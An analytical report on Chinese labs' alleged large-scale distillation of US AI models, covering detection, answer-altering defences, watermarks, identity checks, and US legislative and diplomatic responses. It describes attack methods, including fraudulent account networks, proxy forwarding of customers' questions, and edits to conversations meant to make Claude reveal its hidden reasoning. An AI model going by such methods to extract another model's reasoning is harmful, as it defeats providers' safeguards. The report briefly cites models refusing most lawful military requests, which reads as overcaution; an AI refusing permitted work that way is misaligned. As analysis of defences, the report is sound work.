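The NSA, CISA and FBI asked US AI companies to take three steps immediately: look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly alter answers to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less; and compare suspicious activity with other companies. Antitrust doubts have slowed the cooperation that the last step requires.

The agencies suggested that companies alter answers to suspects by having their models reason in less depth, reach the answer by a different but correct route, or vary the style, according to SecureWorld. They advised companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not suspects, who could then find a way around them. The agencies also recommended rate limits, access controls and red-team tests.

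In the advisory's opening summary, the agencies named three usage signals but gave no thresholds, so a smaller developer would learn what to measure but not which readings call for action.

### Signals from a single account

One of the three signals is heavy use for the price of the subscription. Most subscribers pay a flat fee and use only part of their allowance. The agencies reported that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so several people may be using an account that exhausts its full allowance day and night. The agencies also told companies to watch for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, since most people start slowly, and for accounts that send as many requests as a whole business would.

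All three have innocent explanations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) noted that large business workloads produce some of the same signals, so volume alone cannot prove that a customer is distilling.

A distiller can also keep each account's volume low. The accounts Anthropic reported in February averaged 667 exchanges each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven exchanges a day, which is ordinary chatbot use.

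Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, contains enough detail to make the same calculation for four later campaigns.

| Lab | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
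| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A programmer who uses a coding agent can easily send a few hundred requests a day, because the agent makes a new request for each step of a task. Probably only Alibaba's accounts, on their busiest day, sent far more than that. A request limit low enough to catch Xiaomi or Moonshot would also catch a large share of honest customers.

The content of Moonshot's requests would also have looked normal, because real customers had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions meant for its own Kimi model to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

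### From accounts to campaigns

Companies therefore look for groups of accounts that share a payment method, a network address, a registration pattern or unusually similar timing, and add up each group's traffic. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts each sent about six requests a day, but together they sent almost 30,000.

Companies then examine what the group is asking. In February Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is building a training dataset. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to sort requests into categories, to find these patterns and attempts to draw out Claude's chain of thought. When it is confident that a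 set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

Anthropic also tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Attribution is difficult because labs share suppliers, and some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

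This kind of detection is often slow. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) infers from public reports that companies probably recognise campaigns only in hindsight. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign and now says it blocks requests as well as banning accounts. But a company needs to see many related requests before it can recognise a pattern, and by then the distiller has the answers to the early ones.

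### Why a good detector can still flag mostly innocent users

Distillers control a small share of all accounts, so a detector that rarely errs can still flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a company has 10 million active accounts and distillers control 24,000 of them, the number Anthropic reported in February. The other figures here are invented. Its detector flags 95 percent of the distillers' accounts, or 22,800. The number of honest customers it flags depends on its false-positive rate, the share of honest accounts it flags.

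| False-positive rate | Distillers' accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,800 | 99,760 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 22,800 | 9,976 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 22,800 | 998 | 96% |

A detector that is right about 99 percent of honest customers would still flag more than four of them for every distiller's account.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose the company also looks for links between the flagged accounts, and this check confirms 80 percent of the distillers' accounts but only 2 percent of the honest ones. That leaves 18,240 distillers' accounts and 1,995 honest ones, so about 90 percent of the accounts still under suspicion belong to distillers. However, the company also lets go 4,560 distillers' accounts that it had flagged.

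That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A software company that tests its product on Claude may send thousands of similar prompts from dozens of accounts, all paid for with one company card, and so fail both checks for the same innocent reason. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the honest accounts instead of 2 percent, more than half of the remaining suspects would be innocent.

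Errors therefore matter even to a company with a very good detection system. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts for distillation in one week, which is within its reported range, and was right about 98 percent of them, it would still ban 200 honest customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training, which works even against distillers they have not identified. The most common method is to show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. Anthropic also encrypts the full version. With Claude Fable 5.1 it added "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation before Claude's reasoning. Attackers had often made such edits to get Claude to reveal that reasoning.

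Javaheri and colleagues tested how well showing only summaries of a model's reasoning protects against distillation. They trained small student models on mathematics, using either a teacher's full reasoning or a rough reconstruction of it from the teacher's summaries and final answers. The students trained on reconstructions did worse immediately after distillation, but the gap almost disappeared once all the students had further training by reinforcement learning, which a serious AI lab would probably also do. They found this both with an open-weight teacher and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

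Their explanation is that distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably on the first attempt. A rough reconstruction of the reasoning can be enough because it only has to introduce the student to approaches that sometimes work.

The student models in these experiments had at most three billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large model learning to write software. The result is still a serious problem for companies that rely on summaries, because a summary detailed enough to help an honest user also helps a distiller. Summaries do create extra work for distillers, and they can keep passwords and other secrets in the reasoning from leaking.

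Refusing whole categories of request can work better. Anthropic reported that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards blocked too much. It said Z.AI then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which Z.AI's staff considered less protected. Javaheri and colleagues thought this trade-off sensible for a dangerous subject. A company could hardly refuse programming requests in general, since many of its customers pay for help with programming.

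### Altering the answers

Researchers have published methods for carrying out the agencies' second recommendation. The best known is *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The researchers adjusted the probabilities so that the text would stay plausible but would make a student model trained on it worse at a chosen task.

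They could not know which student a distiller would train, so they used a stand-in called a proxy. They calculated which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on the task, and made a slightly damaged copy by applying that change. If the damaged copy considers a token more likely than the original proxy does, then training on that token tends to push a student in the damaging direction. The teacher therefore picks such tokens more often. It chooses the next token x with probability

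$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\frac{\log p_D(x)-\log p_P(x)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Here p<sub>T</sub>, p<sub>P</sub> and p<sub>D</sub> are the probabilities that the teacher, the proxy and the damaged copy assign to x, given the text so far. τ is the temperature, ε is the size of the change to the weights, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 percent and "hence" 40 percent, and the second term in the formula is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "hence". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 36 percent for "so" and 64 percent for "hence". Either word fits the sentence, but a student trained on thousands of such choices gets worse at the task.

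The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher still answered about 70 percent of the problems correctly, but the student did worse than if it had never been distilled. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 percent before the student did that badly.

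The defence still makes answers much less accurate for honest users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowers the student's accuracy by roughly 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. The student's loss also depends on how passive the distiller is. The original test assumed that the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. When the researchers at ETH Zurich cleaned up the collected text before training, the student recovered much of its accuracy. When they also made twice as many requests, the weaker settings of the defence had almost no effect.

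Distillers will probably make those extra requests because, as Libon and colleagues argued, honest customers usually ask again after a wrong answer, and a distiller can do the same. The more a defence damages the answers, the more repeat requests a company has to accept as normal.

Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. At the two lower strengths, students later trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but mainly because the teacher's own answers had become very poor. The researchers doubted that a company would accept even the 10 percent loss.

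Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, avoided that loss. They let the teacher answer normally, then had a second model rewrite the reasoning to make it bad for training while still leading to the correct answer. They tried many instructions for the rewriter, trained proxy students on the results, and kept the instructions that harmed the students most. Student accuracy fell by up to 61 percent, to below 20 percent on two mathematics tests. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on one test and 22 percent on the other, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

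That improvement probably would not carry over to a leading lab. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the seven-billion-parameter teacher, and a leading lab has no stronger model to correct its best one. Ma and colleagues tested two ways a distiller might respond, and both made the student even worse. But they did not test reinforcement learning after distillation, which is where antidistillation sampling failed.

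Accuracy is also too narrow a measure of what honest users lose, so *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls for tests of whether the reasoning is still fluent and usable. Someone who wants to learn from a worked solution gets little from a correct answer with a poor explanation. An earlier method, in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), keeps the content of the reasoning but changes its form, for example by removing the remarks a model makes to itself as it works. Ma and colleagues considered it better at preserving meaning but limited in its effect on student models.

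Newer work tries to make the changes easier to make or harder to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning, which matters because the agencies reported that Chinese companies check answers for signs of tampering. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning, much as the agencies suggested, and its changes still harmed student models after an automatic paraphraser reworded the text. *The Distillation Game* (2026) treats the problem as a contest in which the student focuses on the answers most useful to it. Libon and colleagues cited the result that existing defences work much less well against such a student.

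At least one company has built something similar into a product. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code in March 2026 and that a spokesperson confirmed the leak. The blogger alex000kim (2026) found a setting in the code that directs Anthropic's servers to add descriptions of fake tools to a session. A student model trained on copied sessions would presumably learn to call tools that do not exist. But distillers can now read the leaked code and look for the fakes.

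### Marks that survive in the student

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a teacher model's answers that a student model picks up during training. It can show afterwards that a model was trained on the marked text, though it does not prevent distillation. Account records cannot show what a model was trained on, because they end when the answer reaches the customer.

Ma and colleagues used their rewriter to add a secret association between two phrases to 10 percent of the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on that reasoning tends to produce the second phrase when a question contains the first. The researchers tested each student 100 times with five questions and 100 times with 20 questions. They ran the same tests on models that had not been distilled to count false alarms.

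| Student model | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 5 / 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% / 0% |

An older method, which replaces words with synonyms, also detected the students in nearly every test. But with five questions it raised a false alarm in more than three quarters of the tests on models that had not been distilled, so it would be useless as evidence. The new watermark survived paraphrasing and filtering, both of which made the student less accurate.

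Zero false alarms in 100 tests is encouraging, but statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. A company would want thousands of tests on unrelated models, and probably several independent watermarks, before accusing a competitor on this basis.

Even a certain watermark match would not identify who collected the answers. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A watermark in SenseTime's model could show that the company trained on Claude's answers, but not that it had opened a false account. The agencies published little evidence for their claim that the six companies accused in September trained on the answers they collected, and a match in one company's model would support the claim about that company. Anthropic's published attributions rest on account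 and network records, and it has not said whether it watermarks Claude's answers.

### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, in what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Users show an original government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal.

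Anthropic can demand these checks when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail them. In February it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which distillers exploited most often to set up accounts.

Restricting access by location does little by itself, because distillers route their requests through other countries. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Identity checks are harder to get around, but account suppliers already use forged documents and recruit real people to pass them, so the checks help mainly by making accounts more expensive.

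If a verified identity cost a distiller an assumed $30, replacing 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000. Replacing Z.AI's 273 accounts would cost about $8,000, which would not deter an AI lab. The checks are more effective when a company also limits what new accounts can do. If each account were capped at 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to reach its peak of nearly 3 million requests a day. Those accounts would have cost $900,000, and Alibaba would have had to pay again after every round of bans. The cap would also annoy new customers who wanted to use a coding agent for a full day's work.

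Identity checks also fail when the account belongs to an honest customer. Anthropic found that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Such a company would pass any check, and it might lose access because of what the thief did.

### When the suspect is innocent

An honest customer whose account is closed knows that something has gone wrong, and Anthropic has an appeal form, but a customer who secretly receives altered answers won't know to appeal. SecureWorld pointed out that by publishing the advice, the agencies have given every heavy user reason to wonder whether their answers have become worse.

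Researchers are at particular risk because their work can look much like distillation. Someone who runs a benchmark sends thousands of similar problems in a short time and often asks the model to show its working. If the company altered the answers, the evaluator would publish a misleading score, and a safety researcher might draw the wrong conclusion about how a model behaves. The agencies' exception for researchers and evaluators is sensible, but it protects only those the company can recognise, which probably excludes a doctoral student with an ordinary account.

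Javaheri and colleagues raised the related objection that a company often cannot make an answer worse for distillers without making it worse for everyone who asks the same question. If it leaves steps out of a mathematical proof, a mathematician loses as much as a distiller does.

There is still a good argument for altering answers in secret. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba learned immediately that it had been caught and moved to the second. If Anthropic had altered the answers instead, Alibaba might have kept paying for poor training data for some time.

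The harm from wrongly flagging an honest customer depends on how the company alters its answers. Changing the style or taking another correct route to the same answer does little harm, so a company could reasonably do either on moderate suspicion. Shallower reasoning is more dangerous because it can make a right answer wrong without warning the person relying on it. In the invented example with a 1 percent false-positive rate, nearly 100,000 honest accounts would receive shallower reasoning. A company should use it only when its evidence is strong enough to justify a ban.

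The changes safest for honest customers may also protect least, and the experiments give companies little reason to think that changes mild enough for those customers to tolerate would stop a determined distiller. Libon and colleagues warned that a defence which looks stronger than it is can create a "false sense of security" and discourage work on better ones.

Companies could reduce the harm by letting researchers register before a large test and by recording every answer they alter. If a company later cleared an evaluator of suspicion, it could identify the altered answers, and the evaluator could rerun those parts of the test.

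## Diplomatic and economic measures against the accused companies

Kratsios's fourth promise was to explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Over the next seven months, the administration protested to Beijing, accused companies by name and threatened sanctions. As of early December 2026, no US penalty against any company for distillation was publicly known.

### The cable and the message to Beijing

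On 24 April, the day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn foreign governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had accused the same three labs in February, so the diplomats were being told to repeat a private company's accusations. The department also sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security.

Just Security argued that the United States needs foreign partners to break up the networks outside China that supply false accounts. Singapore's authorities, for example, can demand a local reseller's records much more easily than the Commerce Department can.

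The message to Beijing imposed no penalty on the accused labs. Just Security urged the administration to tell Beijing directly what consequences further distillation would bring, but the administration had not announced a penalty, so its diplomats had little to threaten Beijing with.

### What the Model Theft Act would do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Model Theft Act in the House on 15 April, eight days before the memo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page on the bill-tracking site The Lobby.

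The bill's term for adversarial distillation is a "model extraction attack". An attack extracts a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, and involves getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in February.

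Open-weight models fall outside the definition, so Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b would not count. American distillers are not covered either.

As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) assigned the first assessment to the State Department. Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), assigns it to the Commerce Department. The table shows the latest date for each step if Trump had signed the June version on 31 December 2026.

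| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce determines who has distilled closed US models and who supplies false accounts | 180 days | 29 June 2027 |
| Commerce reports to Congress and publishes best practices for defence | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| A committee of several agencies votes on adding companies to the Entity List | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes a list of attackers and opens a confidential reporting channel | None set | – |
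| The president may freeze the assets of companies that Commerce has identified | Optional | – |

The assessment would have to cover the attackers' methods, any help from foreign governments and the economic damage. It would also have to explain what the US government is doing to help the companies. Commerce would update its report to Congress every year for three years.

This would give the administration some of the deadlines that the April memo lacked. The best-practice guide, for instance, would help fulfill Kratsios's third promise. The reporting channel would do less to fulfill his first, because the bill only provides for companies to inform the government. The section on the channel doesn't require the government to share information with companies in return, though Just Security presumed that it would.

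The penalties are weaker than the bill's title suggests. The public list would name those who had carried out or directed attacks "in the past year". If that year were counted back from an assessment finished on 29 June 2027, the list would leave out every campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, unless the lab responsible had continued it. The list would also leave out most of whatever Moonshot did to build Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026.

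The Entity List vote is even narrower, covering only attacks that take place after Commerce finishes its first assessment. If Commerce used all 180 days, the committee would have about a month of new attacks to consider before its own deadline, and it could still vote against listing anyone. The limit may be deliberate, since it gives every lab a chance to stop first. But a lab that finished training on Claude's answers before the assessment ended would not face a vote for it.

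Only the asset freeze covers earlier conduct. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most major US sanctions programmes, to block a distiller's property in the United States and its dealings with Americans.

The measures also treat account suppliers unevenly. The committee could vote to put them on the Entity List, but the public list covers only those who conduct or direct attacks. The assessment covers suppliers only if they are "entities of concern", so it might not cover a reseller in Singapore that nobody in China owns or directs.

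### Objections to the bill's definitions

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supported the bill but thought it relied too much on terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often, and can forbid conduct that poses no security threat. She wanted Congress to require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities.

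The text supports her criticism. Its definition of an "entity of concern" covers companies based in China and Russia, but also any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. A doctoral student in Canada who trained a small model on Claude's answers, using one account in their own name, would meet the definition if Anthropic's terms forbade such training. Officials would probably ignore the student, but a law on foreign sanctions should not depend on their good sense, and Maldonado's wording would remove the problem.

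The advocacy group FDD Action took the opposite view in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It argued that the bill already separates theft from legitimate research, because it exempts distillation that the model's owner has approved. That exemption does not help academics who distil commercial models without asking permission.

Maldonado's other main concern was evidence. Commerce would probably base its public list largely on reports from AI companies, and a company named by mistake could not see the case against it. She asked for a public summary of the evidence behind each name, with intelligence sources still protected. This is a modest request, given that the September advisory contained errors in its dates and model names. A summary would let outsiders catch such errors before they led to a sanction.

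Maldonado also noted that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy seeks models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military use. According to research she cited, commercial models have refused up to 98 percent of operationally relevant military requests, so the military has a reason to train around those refusals. She considered this quite different from fraud, because the military would be working with models it had lawfully bought or licensed. But she wanted Congress to write the distinction into law, which would make it harder for Beijing to accuse Washington of hypocrisy.

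### The bill's path through Congress

Supporters tried to attach the Model Theft Act to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes and often carries unrelated measures. Huizenga had drafted his amendment by 17 June, when FDD Action (2026) promoted the idea.

The House apparently left it out. The House Rules Committee allowed votes only on amendments it selected. The entry under Huizenga's name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments for the floor debate, concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House passed the defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

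In the Senate, chip measures had more momentum. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Jim Banks, named three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment that senators expected to add to the NDAA, and the Model Theft Act was not among them.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee draft. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that Democrats were fighting over an unrelated provision on Israel as late as 12 November. Negotiators can add measures that neither chamber voted on to a final defence bill, so the Model Theft Act still had a chance of being included. Its 43–0 committee vote suggests that competition for space was a bigger obstacle than opposition.

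### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. On 22 July, Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported that Kratsios had accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Kratsios had not named any company in April.

Senior US officials also said they would investigate Chinese distillation of American models and might impose sanctions, according to a question that China's Ministry of Commerce publicly answered. This threat had no date, but it went further than the memo's promise to "explore" measures because it linked a possible penalty to a particular kind of conduct.

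The September advisory repeated the charge without explaining its basis. Anthropic's report that Moonshot had forwarded customers' questions to Claude is better evidence of unauthorised use, but account records cannot show how much Fable contributed to Kimi K3.

### China's replies

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the ministry's statement as the first direct Chinese government response to the accusation against Moonshot. The ministry said the American actions "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amounted to a double standard.

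On evidence, the ministry overstated a fair complaint, since Anthropic had explained its attribution to Moonshot but had not published the records behind it.

The ministry's most specific argument was that Chinese models appear too soon after the leading American ones for distillation to explain them. It added that some Chinese models already lead the world. A short interval limits how much a lab can take from a new model, but it does not rule out distillation. A lab can collect a great deal of data within days, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, and can use it late in training to refine a largely finished model.

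On the double standard, the ministry said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. That is plausible, but Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models for others to use. CSET's translators noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies distil American models but also called distillation common in both countries. Both claims can be true, since a common practice may not have occurred in a given case. But calling distillation common does not answer a charge of fraud, and the ministry did not address the allegation about false accounts.

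The double-standard argument is stronger when applied to the American labs' own training data. Johnson observed that it is a fraught question who ultimately owns the data in AI systems. US developers trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and authors and publishers have sued them for it. This weakens any claim that a lab owns whatever its model writes. It matters less for accounts opened with forged documents, which would be fraudulent no matter who owned the models' answers.

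The ministry was partly right about the law. Maldonado, who wants penalties, also thought existing computer fraud and trade secret laws were probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated distillation on an industrial scale. But the government can put a company on the Entity List without creating a new offence.

At the end of its statement, the ministry warned that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests and asked Washington to honour what the two presidents had agreed when they met. When the September advisory accused six companies, a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected those allegations as well. Beijing's position therefore changed little between April and September, although the American accusations became much more detailed.

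### Why the government had not listed anyone for distillation

An Entity List designation is the most readily available penalty. It is severe because suppliers then need export licences, which the government seldom grants. Just Security proposed starting with designation and, if the labs continued, freezing their assets and then those of the resellers that serve them.

DeepSeek's case shows how such a step can stall. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a June article based on a Reuters story. The Model Theft Act would require another committee vote, which would not stop the administration from holding off again.

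In addition to the distillation allegations against DeepSeek, US officials said that it had supported China's military and intelligence services. If the government lists DeepSeek on those grounds, the listing will not show that the government punishes distillation, and other labs will have no reason to think that they could avoid being listed by stopping.

One of the six companies in the September advisory, Z.AI, was already on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added the company, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the advisory, Z.AI was nevertheless distilling US models by mid-2026. One case proves little, especially as the listing had nothing to do with distillation, but it shows that a lab can continue to distil while on the Entity List. The threat of listing also cannot deter Z.AI, since it is already listed.

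IAPS suggested a second existing power, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal American trade secrets. The law would fit better with extracting hidden reasoning, which could well be a trade secret, than with collecting ordinary answers.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. By early December, no such listing and no asset freeze had become public.

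The administration did take one economic step that affects the accused labs. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This addresses the gap that IAPS pointed out in the spring. The rule could matter more than a listing for a lab that rents chips in Southeast Asia, because a listing mainly restricts what American suppliers may sell to the lab itself.

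The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the rule and the American labs' own restrictions as a combined squeeze on Chinese developers. The rule targets Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything, so a lab cannot escape it by closing its false accounts. It therefore does not meet the stricter test for the fourth promise, which requires a material penalty on a named company because of distillation.

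### Whether penalties would change the labs' behaviour

Supporters of penalties argue that private defences raise a distilling lab's costs without giving it a reason to stop. FDD Action wants sanctions that make distillation cost more than it yields.

Whether the threat of a listing deters a lab depends on how likely the penalty is as well as how severe. Suppose, with invented figures, that distillation saves a lab $100 million and a listing would cost it $200 million. The threat deters the lab only if it expects a better than even chance of being listed. No known listing followed the April memo, the July threat or the September advisory, so a Chinese executive could reasonably have put the chance much lower.

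Just Security recommends letting the president withhold a penalty in return for "verifiable commitments", but does not explain how anyone would verify them when labs hide behind resellers. The American companies' records would be the obvious place to look, though they would show only the traffic the companies had detected.

FDD Action also claimed that the bill would close a loophole in chip export controls, because distillation lets a Chinese lab copy American models "instead of building its own". This exaggerates how much distillation can substitute for chips, since a lab still needs chips to distill a model.

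Penalties on individual companies could also do little about abilities already extracted, so they would have to work by preventing future campaigns. Just Security cited an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which found that abilities extracted by a few labs spread to other Chinese developers through published techniques and open-weight releases. If Moonshot were on the Entity List, a competitor could still download an existing Kimi model and build on it.

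These problems are a reason to choose penalties carefully, but the supporters are right that bans alone leave the labs with little to lose. The account suppliers may be the most useful first target, because they serve several labs at once and some operate in countries more willing than China to cooperate with Washington.

### What American businesses fear

Some of the opposition came from the United States, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others objected in a joint letter of 24 July. China's Ministry of Commerce also cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models, and large multinationals that had called distillation a widely used technique. The ministry did not name these companies, and it had an obvious interest in presenting American industry as on its side. Even in its account, the businesses defended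 their right to use Chinese models but did not defend using false accounts to build them.

The risk to the startups depends on the penalty. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so a startup that has already downloaded Kimi's weights could generally keep running them on its own computers. An asset freeze would be much more disruptive. Just Security warned that it could affect payments, hosting arrangements and licences, and a startup might not know whether it could still rely on the model's licence.

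Cloud companies would bear more of the burden under either penalty because they would have to screen their customers. The Model Theft Act would also let the committee list any affiliate that a distiller owned at least half of, directly or indirectly. That rule would make it harder for a lab to continue under another name, but it would oblige cloud companies to find out who owns their customers, which can be difficult, as the account suppliers' forged documents show.

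The Treasury and Commerce departments have ways to reduce the harm. Just Security recommended wind-down periods, which give companies time to end their dealings, and general licences, which permit a category of transactions without individual applications. A general licence for running open-weight models published before the sanctions would address most of the startups' concern. It would barely weaken the policy, because the government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

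## What the campaigns yielded and whether the measures reduced them

Penalties and altered answers are worthwhile only if distillation gives Chinese labs something valuable. US companies and agencies have published a lot about how much text the labs collected, but very little about how much that text improved the labs' models.

### How much text the labs collected

If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 16 to 80 billion tokens. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on the stage of training.

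A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples of good answers. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it fine-tuned R1 on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens.

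| Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Share of V3's pretraining text | Compared with R1's fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (three labs, February report) | 16–80 billion | 0.1–0.5% | 4–19 times as much |
| 150,000 (DeepSeek alone, February report) | 0.15–0.75 billion | 0.001–0.005% | 3–17% as much |
| 151 million (Alibaba, May to July 2026) | 151–755 billion | 1–5% | 35–175 times as much |

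The share of pretraining is tiny because a model needs trillions of tokens to learn languages and facts, and developers can get most of that text from the web. After that, a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach the model to work through a problem and check the result. V3's post-training, which includes fine-tuning, took about 5,000 of the model's 2.8 million chip-hours. The comparison with R1 is more informative because the accused labs mostly wanted reasoning, programming and tool use, which developers teach largely in post-training.

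The number of exchanges overstates how many training examples the labs obtained. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Z.AI during ten days in June, but Z.AI used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. When DeepSeek built R1's dataset, it generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. A lab that filtered Claude's answers as strictly would also discard many of them.

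Some exchanges, however, are valuable even if they never become training text. Anthropic reported that Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments and to research model architectures, and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline. A few thousand such exchanges could be worth more to a lab than a million stored answers.

### What a student model gains

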